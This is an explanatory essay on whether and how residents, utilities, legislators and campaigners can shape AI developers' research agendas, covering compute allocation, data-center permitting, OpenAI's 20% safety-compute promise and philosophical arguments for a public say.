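# Public and civil-society influence over the research agendas of AI developers

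## How AI developers set their research agendas, and what they need from the public

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They decide in private what to research. But their research runs on computers in data centers, which need land, building permits and a great deal of electricity, and public bodies control or regulate all three. Residents, utilities, legislators, campaigners, courts and shareholders have all tried to influence the companies, some through these public controls and some by other means. It is harder to establish how much of this pressure affects the research itself, and how much affects only the construction of data centers or the price of their electricity.

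A research agenda is the set of questions a developer chooses to work on, together with the staff, computing power and time it gives to each. These resources matter as much as the choice of questions, because a company can list a question and give it almost no resources.

Most of AI developers' research falls into four areas. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks by experimenting with algorithms and training data and by training new models. Safety research aims to understand, monitor and control models. A growing body of work automates AI research itself, so that models write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. Developers also apply their models to problems in science and medicine.

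Safety research and capabilities research overlap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish how they use their computers, and it counts any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if the work also makes them safer. Under that rule, training a model to follow instructions more reliably is probably capabilities research, though the developer may well classify it as safety research.

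### Who decides

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives a rare inside account of how the company allocated computing power, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with one of its safety teams. OpenAI gave its teams computing budgets and revised them every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the safety team when its requests were refused, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. At this level, repeated arguments over computing power seem to shape the agenda more than a plan does, and standing inside the company matters. Kahn's sources thought that only one member of the team, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had enough standing to win those arguments.

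Boards influence research less directly, for example by dismissing a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, lost his board seat and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the safety team's trouble getting chips grew worse after that, while another said the trouble had been there from the start. If the five are right, a dispute over who ran the company changed what its researchers could study.

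Investors and customers influence research agendas because the work is so expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Computing costs came to 58% of the company's revenue that quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Such costs give a company an obvious reason to favor research that improves what large customers buy. Investors also watch the scale of computing. OpenAI wrote them a memo estimating that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. At Google DeepMind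 and Meta's AI laboratory, the parent company decides how much capacity goes to researchers and how much to other business, such as advertising systems or cloud rentals.

### Four forms of influence

People outside a developer can affect it in four ways.

- **Veto** means stopping something. A county board refuses to rezone a stretch of farmland, and the data center does not go up there.
- **Condition** means allowing something on terms. A utility commission approves a data center's connection provided that the owner pays for the new power lines.
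- **Direction** means ordering or paying for particular work. A science agency funds a three-year study of how to detect deception by AI models.
- **Advice** means being heard without power to decide. A panel of residents recommends that developers spend more on safety, and the developers read the recommendation and do as they like.

Directing research means choosing its questions. A veto or a condition can shape that choice only if it applies to the research itself, as a law against a certain kind of experiment would. A veto or condition on a building or a power line changes where and when a developer gets computing power, but the developer still decides how to use it.

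### From land to experiments

An experiment on a new training method sits at the end of a long physical chain, and different people control each link.

| Link | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | Landowners, local governments, states |
| Grid connection and electricity prices | Utilities and the state commissions that regulate them |
| Data center and chips | Cloud companies, or the developer's parent company |
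| Computing power | The developer, within what it rents or receives |
| Experiments | The developer's executives and research leads |

In the United States, state governments hold most of the public's power over the first two links. *AI, Energy, and Climate*, an account of a Federation of American Scientists panel, lists their tools as utility regulation, zoning laws, tax incentives and grid planning. State utility commissions have a large say in where a data center can connect and what it pays. The federal government can also offer its own land, and in 2025 the Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for rapid data-center construction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, mentions these sites when describing how technology firms seek federal help with chips, building approvals and energy.

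The public has more formal control over these links than information about them. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Societal Considerations of Data Center Expansion* (2025), Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center said that data-center operators negotiate zoning approval and electricity service in private with localities and utilities. The FAS panelists noted that many operators approach several utilities for the best deal, so forecasters sometimes count one project twice.

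AI developers are often not involved in permit negotiations for the data centers they use. Cloud companies own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use. As of 2026, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic has relied chiefly on Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Anthropic was presumably their sole or main user. An official who wanted something from Anthropic in return for a permit there would probably have had to ask Amazon.

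Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

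Research at any one developer accounts for very little of the electricity that data centers now use. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Running all of it at full power for a year would take about 17 terawatt-hours before cooling, or about 3.5% of what all data centers used in 2025, and only part of that would go to research.

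### Research computing and serving computing

Developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to do research. Serving customers, or "inference for customers", means running finished models to answer the people and businesses that use them. Research includes running experiments, generating training data, and training new models. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic leans further toward research. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

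People who hope to influence research by limiting a developer's power supply face a difficulty, because the developer decides how to divide its computing capacity between research and customers. If a utility commission delays a data center campus that would have added a tenth to a developer's capacity, the commission has no say in which use is cut. A company that needs revenue to pay for its chips may cut experiments to keep serving customers, while one that expects to win by having the next model first may cut customer service to keep experiments running.

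Dean and Larsen's proposal relies on this same flexibility. In a hypothetical example, a developer cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20% and raises the share serving customers to 51%, which would slow research without switching off any chips.

Some computing capacity is harder to redirect to research because the developer may not have operational control over it. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that this accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

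Another question is how much AI research depends on computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, but that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. McCandlish added that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家.

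Kaplan's two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by trying ideas, most of which fail, and every trial needs chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for such experiments rather than for final training runs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts numbers on the relationship with a formula borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

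progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a developer lost half its research computing and kept all its labor, progress would slow by about 27%, since 0.5^0.45 is roughly 0.73. With labor unchanged, the developer would have to lose almost four fifths of its computing for progress to slow by half. The exponents in the formula are assumptions. "Labor" also includes AI agents, which run on chips, so a real shortage would slow progress more than these figures suggest.

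On this picture, electricity limits research only loosely, because a small training run is easy to place somewhere else. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took Anthropic's figure as bad news for international agreements that would work by monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, not all, and that the strongest may have taken more. The size of one run matters less to a local authority or a utility than the developer's total demand, and Anthropic's bill for that demand has been growing about fourfold a year.

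### What outsiders can see

Papers show the research that a developer finished and chose to publish. Job advertisements suggest which teams are growing. System cards, the documents that developers release alongside new models, describe how a model performed on tests of ability and risk. These sources reveal some of the questions a developer is studying, but very little about how many people or chips each line of research gets, which developers do not routinely publish.

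That has begun to change, mostly because of worry about AI systems that build their own successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing between July 13 and 20, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two shares may overlap, since one describes the purpose of the work and the other describes who carries it out. Both are the company's own estimates for a single week. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

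Even outsiders whom a developer invites in cannot share everything they learn. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share drops below half after accounting for the extra chips Anthropic bought to keep its faster researchers supplied, but readers do not have the numbers to settle the disagreement.

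### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Kahn's sources agreed that the team had never received close to 20%, and said that executives routinely turned down its requests for more computing power. A later New Yorker investigation put the figure at 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the aggregator site daily.dev.

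It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had settled what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first with most of it at the end. Under the last interpretation, the company has until July 2027 to keep its promise.

It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still being kept. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said there that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also presented the computing power and the new team together, so readers could reasonably think the computing power was for that team.

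The promise covered only compute "secured to date", which weakened it further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet equaled about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the earlier fleet is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of the later one. "Secured" may also have included chips on order, which would raise the figure. Still, even if OpenAI had delivered in full, a promise that sounded like a fifth of the company's effort could have shrunk to a percent or two of its compute.

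No outsider could hold OpenAI to any of this. The promise specified no unit of measurement or auditor and gave nobody a right to complain. The people who knew the real numbers worked for the company or had recently left it, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Exit agreements at the time let OpenAI take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never used the clause and would remove it.

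Dean and Larsen describe what a checkable version would require. A developer would log every computing job with its owner and purpose, sort the jobs into agreed categories, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor test them. False statements in the publication should carry legal liability, as they do in financial reports. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the margin of error would be at least as large as the share that Anthropic reported for safety in July.

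## Whether dependence on power, land and the grid justifies a public say

A county board can stop a data center, and a utility can keep one waiting years for electricity, but having that power is different from having a right to use it to influence what a developer researches. People who think the public has such a right give at least five reasons. Campaigners often mix several of them in one speech, but they should be considered separately because they support different conclusions. For example, a good reason for making a data center pay for its own substation may not justify telling the company that rents the building which experiments to run.

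### Reciprocity

One argument treats public support as a debt.

1. AI developers and their suppliers receive subsidies, tax breaks and the use of infrastructure that the public paid for.
2. Whoever receives such benefits owes the public something in return.
3. So AI developers owe the public something, and a say over their research could be part of it.

Astra Taylor, a writer and organizer, gave a version of the first two steps in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. Taylor said that a factory used to bring a town jobs in exchange for pollution and tax breaks, while a data center brings a hundred jobs at best. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), who write on technology and democracy, call this an "inequitable bargain" and think it explains why opposition seems fiercest in poorer communities.

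In *AI First*, a report for the progressive Climate and Community Institute, Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026) describe how the federal government supports the AI industry by buying its systems, relaxing environmental rules and keeping old power plants open. They also put the federal taxes that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided in 2025 at $50 billion. A county's tax break for a single data center is better evidence of a special debt to the public, because any profitable company that invests heavily can take many of the deductions behind the $50 billion figure, including one for research done in the United States.

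The standard reply is that a customer who pays full cost owes nothing further, just as a household that pays its electricity bill does not owe the utility a say over what it cooks. On this view, a data center has met its obligations if it pays for its own power lines, buys electricity at a price that covers the cost of supply, and pays ordinary taxes.

Whether data centers pay their full cost is disputed and varies by utility. But if a data center underpays by $20 million a year, the natural remedy is to bill it for $20 million. Reciprocity gives the public a claim to money, or to something worth about as much, and it is hard to see why the payment should take the form of control over research.

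A public body could gain more influence over research by setting conditions before it grants support. For example, a state could offer a tax break only to companies that set aside some computing power for university scientists. Its claim would then rest on an agreement, which is firmer than a general sense that the company owes the public something. But the agreement would bind only the company that signed it. At the Indiana campus that Anthropic uses, that would presumably be Amazon.

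### Scarcity

A debt ends when somebody pays it, but a shortage can outlast any payment.

1. Grid connections, transformers and generating capacity are in short supply.
2. During a shortage, serving one customer means delaying another, even if both would pay full cost.
3. Somebody therefore has to judge which uses matter most, and on a shared network that should be the public.
4. So the public may judge what AI computing is for.

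Yau makes roughly this argument in *Data Center Energy Demand Should be Contested*. Many reformers want data centers to pay for their own generation and grid upgrades, or to cut their demand when the grid is strained. Yau thinks these proposals don't address how many data centers there should be and what they should do. The same grid capacity could supply green steel plants and battery factories, which employ many more people. A factory still has to wait for a transformer if a data center bought the last one, even at full price.

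ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* rejects this kind of ranking. ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually sides with the technology industry, argues that treating AI as a less valuable use of electricity is unfair because data centers support a wide range of economic and public benefits. It adds that speculative and duplicate connection requests often inflate data centers' share of new demand. ITIF would rather speed up connections for everyone, including hospitals and housing, by automating utilities' studies and rewarding grid operators that finish them sooner.

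Faster connections would help, but as long as projects have to wait, someone has to decide which go first. "First come, first served" is one such decision, ranking projects by application date. ITIF also points out that data centers will account for less than 10% of the growth in the world's electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. That is a fair answer to the claim that AI is the main cause of rising demand worldwide, but it is little help to a utility where one proposed campus would be the largest customer.

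The scarcity argument is weaker at its last step, which goes from ranking users of electricity to ranking lines of AI research. British Columbia could single out cryptocurrency miners for a temporary refusal of new connections because a cryptocurrency mine has one recognizable use. The policy survived a court challenge by the company Conifex. An AI data center has many uses, and a utility cannot tell from the meter whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments. Scarcity may therefore justify putting a steel plant ahead of a data center, but to rank one line of AI research above another, a public body would need access to information from inside the developer and a way to compare the value of experiments whose results nobody knows yet.

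### A business "affected with a public interest"

An old idea in American law seems to fit this problem. In 1871 Illinois set a maximum price for storing grain in Chicago's elevators, the large warehouses that held grain from the western states until ships and trains took it east. Nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators. One of them, Munn and Scott, refused to comply and argued that the state was taking its property without due process of law. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the price limit by seven votes to two, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Munn vs Illinois* recounts.

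Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on a principle from a seventeenth-century English treatise on ports, that private property stops being purely private when it is "affected with a public interest". The same argument could be applied to AI.

1. An owner who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use.
2. The public has an interest in what AI developers do with their computers.
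3. So AI developers must accept public control of what they do with them.

In *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability, reaches a similar conclusion without drawing on the legal history. Buck proposes utility-style regulation as an answer to the job losses AI may cause.

Munn supports much less than this. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the public to control an owner only "to the extent of the interest he has thus created". The public's interest in the elevators was in the toll, which farmers and merchants could hardly avoid paying and which the law limited. Nothing in the case suggests that Illinois could have told Munn and Scott what kind of elevator to design next. Even so, Justice Stephen Field warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning would put almost every business at the mercy of the legislature.

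For decades afterward, courts tried to sort businesses into those "affected with a public interest" and those that were not. They gave up in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). During the Depression, New York fixed the retail price of a quart of milk at nine cents. The state convicted Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, for selling two quarts for eighteen cents with a five-cent loaf of bread included. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, even though milk was not a monopoly or a utility and dairy farmers held no special grant from the state. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that there was no closed list of businesses affected with a public interest, and that the phrase meant only that a state could regulate an industry if it had an adequate reason.

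Under Nebbia, a legislature that wants to regulate AI developers does not have to show that they depend on public infrastructure such as the grid, just as New York did not have to show this about grocers. But Munn and Nebbia settle only what the due process clause lets legislatures do. They do not give a town or a neighbor a right to be heard, and they leave open whether controlling research would be wise.

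### Affected interests

Democratic theorists usually start from the people whom a decision touches and pay little attention to the property of whoever makes it.

1. People affected by a decision should share in making it.
2. AI developers' decisions about research affect nearly everyone.
3. So nearly everyone should share in making them.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle to governments. Many later theorists extend it to companies and charities, whose decisions can also affect people far away. *The Right to AI* (2025) extends it to AI and would let affected people set objectives and decide which risks are acceptable, through means such as local AI councils and public audits.

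The principle is circular in practice. Different choices affect different people, so nobody can say who is affected by a decision until it has been made. If a developer builds a system that writes advertisements, copywriters are the people most affected, but if it decides not to, they keep their jobs and may never hear of the decision. To solve this, the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the vote should go to everyone likely to be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

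That is almost the whole human race on almost every question. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts this result as an ideal. Goodin argues that including people with no stake in an issue would do no harm, because if people vote according to their interests, those with none will vote at random and cancel one another out. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it cannot help theorists decide where to draw the boundary around a group of voters, which is what they wanted the principle for, because it implies that there should be no boundary.

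Goodin does limit what voters may decide. Majorities may not take away people's life, liberty or property without due process, and they must protect future generations, who cannot vote. He also argues in the 2007 article that a firm's internal operations, like people's private lives, cannot be open to a vote by everyone they might affect. Because a worldwide vote is unachievable, he suggests compensating outsiders for harm under international law. So a developer could cite even the principle's best-known defender to argue that its research agenda is its own business. Opponents would have to reply that some decisions made inside a firm affect outsiders too much to count as internal.

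Local governments face a further difficulty, because the people near a data center are only a small part of the public that its research affects. Someone who lives beside the Indiana campus has a much better claim than someone in Lagos to decide how loud its fans may be, but about the same claim to decide what Anthropic should study there. If the county used a building permit to steer the research, a few thousand residents would be deciding for billions of people who never chose them. They might decide well, but the principle that people affected by a decision should share in it gives them no special authority over research.

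Fung and Gray also describe more modest uses of the principle. Influence can mean a right to speak, or a duty on the decision-maker to study how a choice will affect other people, rather than a vote. Finding that a group is badly affected and has no influence can also be a warning that something needs investigating. In these forms the principle supports public advice on developers' research, and perhaps a duty on developers to answer it.

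The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks even broad participation is a mistake. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five objections.

- Democratic approval is something people can demand of institutions that hold a certain kind of power over them, as states do, and AI on its own does not hold it.
- Existing governments can already regulate AI, so new forms of participation would duplicate them.
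- Participation takes time and money, which leads to injustices of its own.
- A participating public will overlook moral problems that matter.
- More participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

Himmelreich would instead make the government agencies that handle AI more democratic. The point about duplication is strong against steering research through permits, since a national legislature represents far more of the affected people than a county board does. The point about power has become less convincing. Himmelreich was writing in January 2022, before ChatGPT, when it was easier to regard AI as one tool among many. It is also difficult to leave technical choices to experts and political ones to elected bodies, because some choices, such as how a company divides computing power between safety and capabilities, are both. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues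 (2025) reply to skeptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They consider eight common arguments against democratizing AI to be misconceptions, but grant that it may have real drawbacks.

The customer who pays full cost can make a version of the affected-interests argument too. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) treats voluntary exchange as one way people get power over decisions that affect them. On this view, a utility that sells electricity to a data center has had its say, since it could have asked for more. The argument works for the buyer and the seller, but not for the neighbor who hears the fans or the copywriter, since neither was part of the sale.

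### Leverage

Much of the movement against data centers relies on a more practical argument.

1. Ordinary people have little control over AI, and the companies can outspend them in elections and lobbying.
2. The companies need data centers, which local people can block.
3. So people should block data centers until they get real control over AI.

*Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, makes the case most directly. It describes a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new projects, as "the only leverage we have to force real democratic control over artificial intelligence" rather than as the end goal. Jacobin had also published the opposite view in Buck's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), which argued that moratoriums would worsen the concentration of wealth and that industries tend to move their environmental harms to places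 with weaker government and cheaper labor. Buck wants democratic control of AI but thinks that blocking construction is a bad way to get it.

Taylor and Saul Levin answered in the Guardian in May 2026. Taylor told Democracy Now! that democratic governance was a fine idea but "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control". Taylor sees data centers as chokepoints where people can meet and push back. Taylor also disagreed with Buck about how much AI people want in their lives. This matters for the argument because someone who wants less AI loses nothing if a moratorium only delays it.

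Leverage explains why campaigners would choose to apply pressure at data centers, but it does not show that they have a right to what they demand. Suppose a rival AI company bought the only land where a new transmission line could run, and refused to sell until OpenAI dropped a line of research. The rival would have strong leverage but no right to choose OpenAI's experiments. If a town has a better claim than the rival, the reason must be something other than leverage.

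Campaigners usually give another reason as well. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a national moratorium, makes the affected-interests argument. According to The Nation, he objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) similarly describes data centers as a proxy through which people express a view of AI that they have few other ways to register.

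Leverage has worked against particular data centers. Meta wanted to build a very large one at Zeewolde in the Netherlands, partly on state-owned land. The local council approved the project in December 2021. But the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of the land, and by July 2022 Meta had given up, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The Netherlands later restricted data centers above 70 megawatts to two sites. A state can decline to sell land it owns, so the Senate hardly needed a theory of public rights over AI, and it made no demands about AI. The campaign stopped one data center, but Meta could continue the same research in others.

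Schneier and Sanders support the local campaigns but worry that they distract from the companies' concentrated wealth and political power. The companies can withstand losing many proposals, and may even prefer an argument about buildings to one about whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. Opponents seem to do best against speculative projects that might never have gone ahead. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 and forced a settlement that let construction begin. Schneier and Sanders also think demand for large data centers may fall as smaller models improve and more people run AI on their own devices. In addition to local campaigns, they favor a tax on AI computing, state regulation and publicly controlled AI.

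Taylor could accept most of these objections and still think the tactic worth using. For anyone who wants to influence research, the tactic's weakness is that leverage is only useful with a demand. Taylor hopes for regulation, a jobs guarantee and a link between AI and green energy, none of which is a research question. A town that did ask for a change in research would also need to describe it precisely enough to check whether the developer had made it, or the town could end up with something like OpenAI's 20% promise.

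### The smelter and the private power plant

Two imaginary cases help to show how much of the claim really comes from electricity.

The first is an aluminum smelter, which makes metal by passing an electric current through dissolved ore. A large smelter can use several hundred megawatts, as much as a big AI data center, and smelters in the Pacific Northwest bought cheap electricity from federal dams for decades. If reciprocity and scarcity justify a public say over AI research, they also justify giving a town that supplies a smelter a say over the smelting company's research, such as whether its metallurgists study lighter alloys or cheaper electrodes.

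People think a town with a smelter may demand cleaner air, fair electricity prices and cuts in power use during a shortage, but almost nobody believes the town may direct the smelter's research. When electricity ran short in the West in 2001, the federal agency that sold it paid smelters to stay shut, which didn't require discussing metallurgy with them. Even where the research matters to the neighbors, for instance because a new kind of electrode would end some of the smelter's emissions, the usual approach is to limit the emissions and let the company work out the chemistry.

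Someone who wants democratic planning of the whole economy, as Yau does, might accept that the public should have a say over the smelter's research. That position is consistent, but it doesn't depend on anything special about AI. Anyone who supports a public say over AI research but not over smelter research must think that the research itself is different.

The second case, a developer that makes all its own electricity, is close to reality. A proposed data center in Box Elder County, Utah, would generate and consume more energy than the whole state does now, according to Democracy Now!. Elon Musk's data centers around Memphis rely partly on gas turbines. If the public's claim over research came from a developer's dependence on the grid, the developer could escape that claim by buying turbines.

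The scarcity argument would be much weaker against a developer with its own turbines, although turbines and gas can be scarce too. Any debt for grid upgrades would disappear, but a debt for local tax breaks would remain. Campaigners could no longer put pressure on the developer through the utility, but they could still do so through the building permit. It is less clear how the legal idea from Munn would apply. The U.S. Supreme Court said that an owner could end public control "by discontinuing the use". The developer has done that if the relevant use is drawing power from the grid, but not if it is building AI that affects everyone.

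Neighbors would still have many reasons to object to a site that left the grid. Residents oppose the Utah project even though it would generate its own power, and estimates suggest that it could raise the state's greenhouse gas emissions by half. Taylor describes the turbines in Memphis as highly polluting. Leaving the grid can therefore strengthen the case for controlling the site. It doesn't change the case for controlling the research, which suggests that this case never depended much on electricity.

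### Risk as a different ground

A better explanation of why AI differs from aluminum is that some AI research could seriously harm people with no connection to the company.

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their consent, or at least without permission from a body that can speak for them.
2. Some AI research exposes outsiders to such a risk.
3. So that research needs consent, wherever its electricity comes from.

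Fung and Gray open with an example of this kind from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas uses a giant gun to fire sulfur into the upper atmosphere and cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate, and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray ask who else should have a say, and readers would not base their answer on who supplies the gun's electricity.

Both imaginary cases are easy to decide on the risk argument. The town has no claim over an alloy experiment that endangers almost nobody outside the plant, but it would have one if the smelter planned an experiment that could poison the valley. A developer that buys its own turbines does not make a dangerous experiment any safer. There is a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council called a temporary halt to some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 because it was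 worried about organisms escaping from the laboratory.

This argument covers much less research than the others would. Studying how an existing model represents grammar carries hardly any risk for outsiders, but training a model to break into computer networks might carry a lot, and so might letting models design their successors with little supervision. The argument also supports only certain forms of influence. A right to refuse a risk lets someone veto an experiment or set conditions on it, but not choose what the developer studies instead.

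The main difficulty with this argument is its appeal to consent. Driving a car puts other people at risk, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to agree first. Most people therefore accept small risks without individual consent and leave larger ones to governments. For AI, that means somebody has to decide which experiments are dangerous enough to need permission, and experts disagree very widely about the danger. A national legislature could decide for its own citizens, but an accident might not stop at the border. Refusing permission can also do harm, because the delayed research might have led to a medicine or a better way of controlling AI. The argument still supports some public process of approval, but it gives little guidance on how cautious that process should be.

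### Who should choose the questions

Arguments based on electricity use or risk do not explain why the public should have a say over harmless research it wants more of, such as work on a neglected disease. That question is part of an older dispute about whether society should direct science at all.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic defense of letting scientists govern themselves in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle together, each watching what the others have fitted and looking for the next piece that has become possible. He argued that no supervisor could plan this work, because the next step depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. A central authority could therefore stop or damage science, but could not usefully steer it. Polanyi recalled that in January 1945, six months before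 the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC program to name a practical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher took the other side in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" if it pursues the questions that a representative group of citizens would choose under ideal conditions. The citizens would learn from experts what each line of research could achieve and how likely it was to succeed. They would also hear what other people needed and revise their own wishes in response. Then they would agree on priorities and on moral limits to how scientists could pursue them.

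Kitcher uses the ideal discussion as a standard for judging the research that a society actually does. A society could fall short of it because scientists follow their own curiosity, or because companies study only what they can sell. Kitcher does not propose holding the discussion or putting research projects to a popular vote. He sees a real danger that uninformed voters might neglect work whose value they could not see.

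AI developers would have trouble using Polanyi's argument, because the jigsaw works only if everyone can see the pieces, and developers keep many of their results secret. The argument also relies on scientists choosing their own problems, whereas at OpenAI executives decided which teams got computing power. Polanyi was mainly defending academic science, and a research program run by a company's managers already has the central direction that Polanyi distrusted. Still, Polanyi's doubt about planners also applies to public ones, since a citizens' board that took over the quarterly computing budget would know less about the experiments than the executives it replaced.

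Kitcher's standard avoids some of that problem because it applies to a society's research as a whole. If developers neglect a question that informed citizens would consider important, the public can pay someone else to study it instead of requiring a developer to do so.

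## Land-use permits, moratoriums and local votes

Residents already have a good deal of power over buildings, whether or not they have a right to influence AI research. Bommarito (2026) explains in *Moratorium Nation* that US states have a general "police power" to protect health, safety and welfare, which the federal government lacks, and that states give parts of this power to cities and counties through zoning laws. Local officials can therefore stop a data center or set terms for it, but only for reasons and by methods that state law allows.

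### From farmland to data center

A data center project usually begins when a builder buys land or an option to buy it. Neighbors cannot vote on a private sale, and they may not know who will use the data center. In Culpeper County, Virginia, residents faced a proposed $12 billion campus with no confirmed user, though reports suggested Google or Meta (Data Center Watch, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*).

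Residents have more control over public land. According to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, a builder proposed an $8 billion data center at a former General Motors plant owned by the city of Janesville, Wisconsin. The city could decline to sell, and in November 2026 voters also required a public vote on any project on the site costing more than $450 million.

Whether officials can refuse a data center depends on the zoning. If the local code allows data centers "by right", officials must approve any plans that comply. If the code requires special approval, or zones the land for farming, they can refuse. Changing the code can therefore matter more than fighting one project. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, concluded that it had no power to impose a moratorium and ended by-right approval instead.

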